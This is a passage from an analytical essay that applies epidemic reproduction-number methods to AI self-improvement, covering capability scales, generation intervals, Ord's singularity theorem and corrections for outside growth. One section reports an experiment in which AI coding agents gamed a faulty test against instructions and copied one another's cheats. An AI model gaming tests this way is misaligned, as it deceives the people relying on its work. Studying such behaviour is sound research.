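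Small increments of capability seem to avoid these difficulties, and at least one formal model of AI research uses them as its unit. If each hundredth of a point on a chosen scale counts as an individual, all individuals are the same size, and splitting one advance into a hundred releases does not change the number of individuals.

However, the increments are equal only on the chosen scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half of the time. The forum essay points out that this rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. On the ECI, the same step was about five points on top of 150. So those ten weeks added more increments than all the earlier history of AI if an increment is a minute of time horizon, but added about 3% to the total if it is an ECI point.

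### How the scale changes R

Suppose that a measure of capability grows in proportion to e^(rt). Raising the measure to a positive power p gives e^(prt), so the growth rate becomes pr. If all generation intervals have the same length T, R was e^(rT) and becomes

e^(prT) = R^p.

Squaring a measure turns an R of 2 into an R of 4, even though the squared measure puts every model in the same order and describes the same history.

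The effect is large with real figures. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples every year. If the generation interval is six months, a value chosen only for illustration, efficiency grows by a factor of √3 in one interval, so R is about 1.73. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold annual growth, which give an R of about 1.87 and 3.16.

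R can be much smaller or much larger when it is calculated from the ECI. The record score was 174 in November 2026, and Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. If the score itself is the measure of capability, capability is growing by about 8% a year, which gives an R of 1.04 over six months. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the exponential of the score, so adding 14 points multiplies capability by e^14, or about 1.2 million. Over six months the factor is e^7, so R is about 1,100.

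| Measure | r (per year) | R with equal six-month intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| ECI before Epoch AI rescaled it | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Time horizon, calculated from the unscaled index | 2.03 | 2.76 |
| Exponential of the ECI | 14 | 1,097 |

All five are *naive* reproduction numbers, meaning they don't correct for growth driven by inputs from outside the loop. Algorithmic efficiency excludes gains from using more computing power, but the other four rows describe roughly the same trend.

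The unscaled figures come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve and depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by the same positive number and dividing the slopes of the curves by it. The data therefore don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues chose both by convention, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and the trend at 0.55 a year.

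Epoch AI later stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It calls the scale arbitrary and absolute values "meaningless by themselves". If Epoch had added 1,000 to every score, the R of 1.04 would have been 1.006. Taking the exponential removes the effect of a shift but not of a stretch. If Epoch had set the two reference models ten points apart instead of twenty, the R of 1,097 would have been 33.

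With growth this fast, R also depends heavily on how much the intervals vary. The exponential growth rate r times the mean interval T is 7, so R would be 8 if the intervals were exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, instead of the 1,097 given by a fixed six-month interval.

If r is the growth rate of the *level* of capability, R is above one on every scale that rises as models improve. Its size depends on the scale, so the only scale-independent result is that models are improving. In the Euler–Lotka equation, however, r is the growth rate of births, which here are the increments gained each month. The level and the births grow at the same rate when growth is exponential, but the ECI has been rising in a straight line. It gains the same number of points every month, so r is zero and R is exactly one. On the exponential scale R is still about 1,100, while on the logarithm of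 the ECI the monthly gains shrink by about 8% a year and R is 0.96. The same progress can therefore put R above, at or below one, depending on the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem in their own calculations because they multiply two numbers: the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. Squaring the capability measure doubles the first number and halves the second, so the product stays the same. But the growth rate of capability alone is not enough to calculate that product.

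### Whether intelligence has a natural scale

An agreed natural scale for intelligence would determine which of these answers to use. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that there is no such scale. First, people disagree about what to measure. Some would average a system's performance over many tasks, while the AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't determine what numbers to assign.

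Ord's example is chess. Players' Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in strength. If a program rated 3,000 gains 100 points a year and the generation interval is six months, R is 1.02 when calculated from its rating and 1.33 when calculated from its strength. Researchers often choose between such scales for convenience. For instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons to make progress approximately linear.

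The forum essay goes further than Ord and questions whether even the *gaps* between ECI scores have a definite meaning. Their sizes depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the data about as well, and if each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would show little more than the order of the models. The broad trend would be much the same with a different curve, as the essay notes. This gives some reassurance about the direction of progress, but R also depends on proportions, which are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero.

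Ord finds that the choice of scale often affects whether capability is growing faster than exponentially. It doesn't affect whether capability is heading for infinity at a finite date, at least for measures that Ord calls "similar", meaning that if either one grows without limit, so does the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, but a program's average time between failures and its percentage of correct answers are not, because the time can become infinite when the percentage reaches 100. R still depends on the choice of scale, even among similar measures, because it depends on how fast a measure grows at finite levels.

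One could instead define the capability scale by its effect on research, so that two units mean twice as much research as one. But building that scale would require measuring how much additional research a more capable model makes possible, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest part of their calculation to measure.

### Physicists and Feynman diagrams

A reproduction number can make sense outside biology when the unit is well chosen. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) applied epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. The individuals are physicists who have adopted the diagrams. A physicist either uses them or doesn't, and two adopters can teach about twice as many newcomers as one.

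The parents are unusually well documented because one of the team, the historian David Kaiser, used letters, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct who had learned from whom. Almost every early adopter had repeated contact with other users first, and the team knew of only one case in which physicists learned the method well enough from publications alone. The team counted adopters by going through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page. Citations would have been misleading, because some authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams and others used the diagrams without citing the papers. Tracing the parents of AI research ideas through citations could lead to the same mistakes.

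Bettencourt and colleagues fitted three models to the number of adopters over the first six years in the United States and Japan and over eight years in the Soviet Union. The table shows the average R₀ across the parameter values that fitted well.

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists adopt at once | 6.8 | 17 | 6.1 |
| Physicists first spend time learning | 23 | 105 | 56 |
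| Learning time, repeated contacts and sceptics | 15 | 65 | 25 |

Japan has the highest R₀ in every model, which fits what historians know about how closely its physicists shared their work. But the size of R₀ depends heavily on the model. For the Soviet Union the estimates range from 6 to 56, although all three models fit the data almost equally well, with errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 authors per data point.

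The estimates are so high mainly because physicists seldom abandon a useful method. In the model with a learning period, the best fits had people using the diagrams for 13 to 40 years, far longer than the data cover. Most of an adopter's students would therefore learn the method too late to affect the early growth rate. Improvements to AI algorithms may also stay in use for years, so R would be hard to estimate from early growth even with a well-defined unit.

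### Cheating among AI agents

Experimenters can record every contact between AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a form of cheating in programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass it. Here an individual is an agent that cheats, and its possible parents are the agents whose cheating code it saw.

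Vaid's largest experiment used twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%.

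The rise from 11% to 30% is a factor of about 1.4 per round. This isn't a clean estimate of R, because an agent could repeat its own cheat in later rounds and some cheating had no parent. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the cheating in the first round must have started elsewhere. In a separate experiment with small teams, the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Cheats without a parent are equivalent to imported cases, and Vaid could identify them because the experiments controlled what each agent saw.

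Agents also differed in susceptibility. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, while most agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna copied the cheat, so an R measured in one group of agents might not apply to another. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the rates may differ in other kinds of work.

### Copying and improving

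Feynman diagrams and cheating both spread by copying. The hundredth physicist to learn the diagrams acquires the same method as the first, so each adopter can count as one individual. AI research, however, has to produce something new each time. If a better training method spreads from one company to twenty, it gains nineteen adopters but is still one improvement, and a company that already uses it gains nothing from a second copy.

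The two processes also have different limits. An idea stops spreading when everyone who might use it has it, and researchers can estimate how many people that is. Nobody knows how many discoveries remain. Each discovery may use up an easy opportunity, making the next one harder, or it may open up several others. Two equally capable groups of researchers could therefore have different numbers of "offspring" only because one started later.

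Fast spread does not require any improvement. Vaid's agents ran on released models that were not trained further, so the habit passed from agent to agent without any model becoming more capable. Similarly, the number of physicists using Feynman diagrams measures how widely the method spread, but not how many discoveries they made with it. Adoption still matters to the AI research loop, because an improvement that nobody uses cannot help to produce the next one. But a reproduction number for adoption would describe only adoption, and could be well above one even if each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement.

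## What the generation interval of AI research could be

Even if researchers agreed on a unit of AI progress, they would still need a generation interval to calculate R. The earlier figure of 1.73 for algorithmic efficiency used an illustrative interval of six months. A gain in one AI system can help produce a gain in a later one by several routes, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that these take anywhere from seconds to decades.

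### The candidate cycles

The shortest cycle involves an agent's harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects the text it receives at each step. An agent can rewrite its own harness and run the new version within seconds.

Changing the model itself takes longer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, followed by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) said that pretraining a leading model kept large data centres busy for several months. Post-training took far less time, though it was getting longer and contributing more to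 what models could do. Davidson's companion note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), gave rough figures of about three months to train a leading model and one to two years between such models.

Hardware cycles are the slowest. AI could design better chips for existing factories, but someone still has to make and install the chips before they speed up research. A new manufacturing process takes much longer. Ord's example of a cycle lasting decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips.

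| Cycle | Length |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a harness | seconds |
| Post-training | far shorter than pretraining in early 2025, but growing |
| Pretraining a leading model | about three months in early 2025 |
| Gap between record scores on the ECI | 16 to 104 days from September 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gap between major new models | one to two years in early 2025 |
| Developing a new way to make chips | decades |

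The gaps between record scores come from Epoch AI's list of release dates. They are much shorter than Davidson's one to two years because the list includes models from competing companies and small upgrades as well as major ones.

Several of these figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures, none of which is the length of a cycle: how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

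### The gap between releases is not a generation interval

Release dates show how often new models appear, but not the generation interval, which is how long a gain in one model takes to help produce a gain in another. Similarly, babies in a large city are born minutes apart because there are many mothers, but the generation interval depends on the mothers' ages, which are mostly between 20 and 40.

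Suppose a company has three teams that each take six months to build a model, and they stagger their schedules so that a new model comes out every two months. The model released in January can help only with models that a team starts building in January or later, and the first of those comes out in July. The generation interval is therefore at least six months, even though releases are two months apart.

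The generation interval can also be shorter than the gap between releases. A company that releases one model a year may use several unreleased versions in its own research in the meantime, and each can contribute to the next.

The delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) fits the meaning of a generation interval because it covers the whole time between a gain in capability and its return as greater research capability. This includes the time researchers take to start using the better model, find an improvement with it, test that improvement and train it into a successor. Burtsev did not measure the delay but made plausible guesses of half a year in the main scenarios, 0.3 years for laboratories that work in isolation and one year for competing blocs of countries.

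### How the choice changes R

The table shows R for each interval if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that r is 1.10 per year. The last row again uses the six-month interval, but with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

| Generation interval | Growth in efficiency per year | R if all intervals are equal | R if intervals are exponentially distributed |
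|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3-fold | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 months | 3-fold | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 3-fold | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 6-fold | 2.45 | 1.90 |

These reproduction numbers are all naive because they assume the loop is closed to outside inputs. If it were, stopping growth would require blocking about 4% of the loop's effect with a 14-day interval, and 89% when every interval is two years.

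The shape of the distribution hardly affects R for the short intervals, but it changes R almost threefold for the two-year interval. R for a real cycle probably lies between the values in the two columns. For example, if training always takes three months and the other steps together take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of three months, R is 1.68 for threefold growth.

The growth rate is uncertain too. The threefold figure comes from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across those models, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With equal six-month intervals, R is between 1.34 and 2.52 over that range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per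 Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and finds that the computation needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. With the same six-month interval, R is then between 4.0 and 7.7.

These estimates measure somewhat different things, so better data might bring them closer together. But better efficiency data would not determine the generation interval, and for threefold growth, R ranges from 1.04 to 9 depending on the interval alone.

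### Overlapping cycles

AI companies run overlapping research cycles. While one model is in pretraining, researchers keep improving the harness around the previous model and looking for better training methods. Some of those methods come too late for the current training run and have to wait for the next one. One gain can therefore lead to further gains after several different delays, and researchers could use the multi-route equation to calculate R only if they knew how much each route contributes.

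Short cycles are the easiest to observe. In two years, a company could record thousands of changes to a harness, a few pretraining runs and no complete cycle of new chip-making technology. Software engineers also keep dated records of every change, but nobody can say exactly how much an AI system's help with a chip design contributed to a model built years later.

Growth adds to this bias, as it does in contact tracing. Suppose that efficiency triples every year and that each gain leads to further improvements, half of them after 14 days and half after two years. The correct R is 1.87. An observer who traced this month's improvements back to their sources would find that only about 10% of the intervals lasted two years. If the records covered only the past 18 months, the two-year intervals would be missing and the observer would estimate R at 1.04.

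The cycles that are easiest to observe may also matter least. Ord argues that a harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might make some gains, but they would probably soon run out unless the model also changed.

### Intervals that shrink

The Euler–Lotka equation assumes that the generation interval distribution g stays fixed. AI research could break this assumption, because an AI system that speeds up research may shorten the time it takes to produce the next one.

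Suppose that each six-month cycle multiplies efficiency by 1.73, and that AI then halves the length of every step. If each cycle still multiplies efficiency by 1.73, efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Someone who kept using the six-month interval would now calculate an R of 3 and wrongly conclude that each gain was leading to more gains than before, when it was only leading to them sooner.

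The same ambiguity affects METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Shorter cycles could explain that, but so could cycles of the same length that each achieve more. If the cycles got shorter, R might not have changed.

AI is also unlikely to shorten every step equally. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Similarly, if three months of a six-month cycle are engineering and three are training, making the engineering 1.6 times as fast shortens the cycle only to 4.9 months. A company can also deliberately lengthen the interval by waiting before it uses a new model for research.

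### Ord's theorem

Ord asks what would happen if the intervals kept shrinking. Many models of AI research describe progress with a continuous equation in which a measure of capability, A, grows at a rate of kA^s, where k and s are constants. Growth is exponential if s is 1, but if s is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a **singularity**. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year, it equals 1/(1 − t) after t years and becomes infinite after one year.

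Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The models may still describe the period before growth reaches some limit, so it matters which conditions produce this kind of growth.

In a continuous equation, every gain starts producing further gains immediately. Ord replaces it with a loop that takes time to complete. Suppose each trip around the loop takes a year and adds A² to capability A. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after any number of years, because it has had only a finite number of increases, each of finite size.

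To become infinite by a certain date, A therefore needs infinitely many trips around the loop before that date. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof is short. If the intervals add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A cannot exceed its starting value plus that total. If the intervals have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, and A passes every finite level by the end of that time.

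Ord calls the first requirement, that the intervals add up to a finite total, the Zeno condition. Intervals of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on meet it because they add up to two years. Intervals of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also approach zero, but they fail the condition because their sum eventually exceeds any number of years.

A model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. In it, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If R is the factor by which speed multiplies per trip around the loop, R stays at 2 throughout, and all the acceleration comes from the shrinking intervals.

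A singularity can happen even if R is always below one. Suppose the gains from successive trips are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and small, equal increments of capability count as individuals. Each generation then has fewer individuals than the last, so R stays below one, though it gets closer to one. The gains still add up to infinity, so capability becomes infinite in finite time if the intervals meet the Zeno condition. The rule that growth dies out when R is below one depends on g being fixed.

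### A shortest possible interval

If every cycle takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit before any date, and a singularity is impossible. Ord thinks that such a minimum is very likely, because each kind of cycle seems to need one.

Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose that the doublings in Solomonoff's model could never take less than a month. They would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, then one month each. At the end of the fourth year, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed would multiply by 4,096 every year.

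Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI shortened the cycle. Once the cycle stopped getting shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off as improvements ran out. This assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each cycle instead added a constant amount, capability would rise linearly once the cycle stopped getting shorter.

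Burtsev finds a similar limit in a continuous model with a fixed delay, τ. The rate at which a small gain is amplified cannot exceed (ln R)/τ, however much research effort goes into the loop. This matches the growth rate r that the Euler–Lotka equation gives when all generation intervals are equal. With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, gains can double no faster than every six months, and only a shorter delay or a higher R would raise that limit.

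Knowing whether growth leads to a singularity is little help in predicting how fast progress would be over any realistic period. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability, A. This meets both conditions, but the singularity comes only after about 100 years. If A starts at 1, it is only about 70 after fifty years, when each trip takes less than a thousandth of the time light takes to cross an atom. In a contrasting example, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This never produces a singularity, but A would overtake its value in the first example within a few years.

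Measuring intervals couldn't confirm the Zeno condition either, because the condition concerns the whole infinite series. Any finite list of shrinking intervals is consistent with the condition holding or failing. Measurements could help show how close the intervals are to a practical minimum.

That minimum also has to hold for every cycle that could sustain progress on its own. A three-month minimum for pretraining would not rule out a singularity if harness changes alone could sustain progress with a cycle of seconds. Ord answers that the fastest cycles would soon run out of gains. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about AI research and does not follow from the theorem. Ord also warns that ruling out a singularity does not make fast progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would happen every year.

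### Why doubling time is not a substitute

Observers can measure how long AI capability takes to double more easily than they can measure a generation interval. But the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, so it contains no information beyond the growth rate. Using it as T in the equal-interval formula gives

R = e^(r × ln 2 / r) = 2,

whatever the process. A slow-growing epidemic, a fast-growing one and AI research would all have an R of exactly 2.

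It also fails as a test for a singularity. Suppose that every trip around the loop takes one year and squares capability.

| End of year | Capability | Doubling time during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 12 months |
| 2 | 16 | 6 months |
| 3 | 256 | 3 months |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.5 months |

The doubling time halves every year and approaches zero, but capability is finite at every date because the generation interval is always a year. Solomonoff's model has the same series of doubling times (12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months), but each lasts for only one doubling rather than a whole year as in the table, so computing speed becomes infinite six weeks after the 1.5-month doubling ends.

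A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Ord points out that if a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

### Training time as a limit

Long training runs are the most obvious reason the interval might have a lower limit. Before Ord's paper appeared, Eth and Davidson examined them as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They concluded that training time would probably delay such an explosion rather than prevent it, though they called the question open.

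Eth and Davidson argue that progress need not always wait for a new training run. Developers can also improve harnesses and prompts or fine-tune a model briefly, and they may find ways to modify parts of an existing model. Training runs can also get shorter. If a better algorithm makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner. The length of a run is partly an economic choice, and when progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is ready. Eth and Davidson wrote that if every run were somewhat shorter than the last, runs "could eventually approach zero duration".

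Ord's theorem makes the condition for a singularity stricter, because training runs would also have to shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord expects them to reach a minimum length instead. Both positions allow for training to become much faster than it is now, and they differ mainly on whether it makes sense to extend the trend indefinitely.

Davidson's note estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. In the central case, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The pace still accelerates with retraining, but doubling it takes six doublings of efficiency, about 20% more, because one goes into halving the training time instead of making models more capable. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two. Both results assume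 that companies can spread training over enough chips to turn lower computing needs into shorter runs.

Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models that start when AI has fully automated AI research. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the models, for different assumed lengths of the first training run.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
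|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining causes a much longer delay here than in the first calculation because the spreadsheets start with research already fast and training still slow. The delay would be shorter if companies gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up. Davidson presents the note as rough work and expects capability to reach some other limit before infinity.

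The spreadsheets can reach infinity because they treat retraining as continuous. Half of the computing power always goes into training, and any extra training immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Because these models have no shortest cycle, Ord's objection applies to their final stage but not necessarily to the earlier months.

The shorter the floor, the later it would matter. In Davidson's central case, training time halves for every six doublings of software efficiency. If that ratio held, a 100-day run would shrink to 30 days after a roughly 1,400-fold improvement in efficiency, but to one day only after a trillion-fold improvement. A floor of a month could therefore slow the acceleration fairly early, but AI developers might run out of better algorithms before they reached a floor of a day.

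## Growth fed from outside the loop

The naive method gives a reproduction number above one for any growing quantity, so its results for algorithmic efficiency, such as 1.73 with a six-month interval and 3.0 with a one-year interval, had to be above one. It would also give a number above one for a disease that never spread between an island's residents, if the number of people arriving already infected rose each week. The inference therefore can't show by itself that AI research sustains its own growth. Whether it does also depends on how much of the growth comes from outside the loop.

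### Adding an outside input

Let m(t) be the number of births per day that have no parent in the population. In an epidemic, these are people who caught the disease elsewhere. In AI research, they are the progress that would have happened without help from earlier AI systems. The renewal equation becomes

b(t) = m(t) + R ∫ b(t − a) g(a) da.

Suppose that births grow steadily at rate r and that outside births are a constant share s of the total. Then m(t) is s b(t), and dividing everything by b(t) gives

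1 = s + R φ(r),

where φ(r) is again the average discount factor, ∫ g(a) e^(−ra) da. The naive reproduction number is 1/φ(r), so

R = (1 − s) × naive R.

In the following invented outbreak, every generation interval is six days and the true R is 0.8. The health office closes the border after day 12.

| Day | Imported cases | Local cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
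| 12 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 18 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 24 | 0 | 2,560 | 2,560 |

Until day 12 the total doubles every six days, so the naive R is 2. But 60% of cases are imported, so R is actually 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An official who trusted the naive figure would try to prevent half of all local transmission, although closing the border would be enough to make the outbreak shrink.

Whenever R is below one and imports grow steadily, the total eventually grows at the same rate as the imports, and R determines only how many local cases accompany each imported one. If R is above one, the imported share s can stay constant only if imports grow faster than the local outbreak would alone. Otherwise local cases outgrow the imports, s falls towards zero and the naive R becomes correct.

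### How epidemiologists separate imported cases

Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Improved inference of time-varying reproduction numbers during infectious disease outbreaks*, showed that accurate estimates require separating local transmission from imported cases. They applied the method to outbreaks of H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and built it into EpiEstim, a software package for estimating R during an outbreak. It amounts to subtracting the imports from one part of the earlier formula for R at any moment:

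R(t) = (b(t) − m(t)) / ∫ b(t − a) g(a) da.

The numerator excludes imported cases because no resident infected them, but the denominator includes them because they can infect residents. This version doesn't require growth to be steady or the imported share of cases to be constant.

Someone still has to decide which cases are imported. *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases* (Creswell, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used Ontario data that labelled a COVID-19 case as imported if the patient had left the province in the 14 days before symptoms began. Patients with unknown travel histories counted as local, which makes R too high if some of them caught the disease elsewhere. R is too low if people who travelled but caught the disease after coming home are counted as imported. *Estimation of local time-varying reproduction numbers in noisy surveillance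 data* tested simulated error rates averaging up to 50%. If the health office in the invented outbreak labelled 30% of its local cases as imported, it would calculate an R of 0.56 instead of 0.8.

The simple correction also assumes that imported cases infect as many people as local ones do. Creswell and colleagues point out that quarantine can make them infect fewer, while business travellers may meet more people than most residents and infect more. If an imported case infects f times as many people as a local one, the steady-growth formula becomes

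R = naive R × (1 − s)/(1 − s + fs).

With f at 0.1, the case counts up to day 12 would imply an R of 1.74, and closing the border would not stop the outbreak. An f this low is realistic. *EpiRegress*, a study of four places with strict border controls, estimated that the average imported COVID-19 case caused from 0.02 local cases in New Zealand to 0.10 in Taiwan. When imports made up much of the caseload, standard methods put R below one if they treated imported cases as equally infectious, and above one if they left those cases out. *Accounting for Imported Cases in Estimating the Time-Varying Reproductive Number* reports that R for local cases in Hong Kong rose above one in late March 2020, which other common methods missed.

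Using the simple correction for AI research therefore means assuming that a gain from new chips helps later AI-assisted research as much as an equal gain that AI systems found.

### Apparent contagion in financial markets

Epidemiologists can ask patients where they have been to identify imported cases. Without that information, anyone estimating R has to infer the imports from the same counts, and the result can be badly wrong.

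Economists face this problem when they ask how much trading is a reaction to earlier trading. They often use a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, in which events arrive at some background rate and each event can trigger others. This model is a version of the renewal equation with an outside input, applied to random events. The average number of events that one event directly triggers, called the branching ratio, corresponds to R. When activity is steady, the branching ratio equals the share of events that earlier events triggered.

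Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, tested what happens when the background rate changes but the fitted model assumes it is constant. They counted the price changes on each trading day in a contract based on the S&P 500 share index, then generated artificial days with the same average activity. Within each artificial day, events happened independently at a constant rate, so no event triggered another and the true branching ratio was zero. They fitted the self-exciting model to the artificial data in successive two-month windows from 1998 to 2012, and it gave a ratio of around one for almost the whole period.

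This happens because a busy day produces many events close together, and a model with a constant background rate can explain the cluster only as events triggering one another. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two artificial series that both had a true ratio of 0.5 but background rates 40% apart, the estimate was 0.9, and with rates 60% apart it was 1. A standard test of the model's fit did not reveal the error.

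Researchers can just as easily make the opposite error. If they assume a background rate that follows every rise and fall in activity, nearly all events look external and the ratio falls towards zero. Filimonov and Sornette wrote their paper partly to dispute a claim by Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud that markets operate close to a ratio of one. The simulations show that this claim needs independent evidence about the background rate, but they do not prove that real markets are further from a ratio of one.

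AI progress has had similar shifts, and the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that one of them may explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and many people did credit coding agents. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic's acceleration could be the delayed benefit of the same training method. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because better coding agents and a late start on reasoning models could both have contributed. But anyone who fitted a loop with constant outside input to Anthropic's scores would attribute the whole acceleration to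 the loop.

### The share of progress that AI must cause

The corrected R is above one only if the loop's share of progress, 1 − s, is greater than 1 divided by the naive R. The table applies this to efficiency that triples every year, with equal generation intervals.

| Generation interval | Naive R | Share AI must cause for R to exceed one | R if AI causes 20% | R if AI causes 50% | R if AI causes 80% |
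|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04 | 96% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 58% | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 33% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 9.0 | 11% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

A longer generation interval lowers the share of progress that AI must cause for R to reach one, because today's gains then come from an earlier time, when there were fewer gains to produce them. If AI causes half of all progress, R is below one with a six-month interval and above one with a one-year interval. So even a perfect measurement of AI's share would not show whether R is above one without the generation interval.

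The share in the table is the part of this month's progress that would be missing if earlier AI systems had contributed nothing. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for code written by Claude probably overstates this share. Without Claude, people would have written some of that code themselves and skipped the parts that mattered least. Progress also depends on choosing good experiments and having the chips to run them. The figure could in principle understate the share, since a few lines of AI-written code might contain an important discovery.

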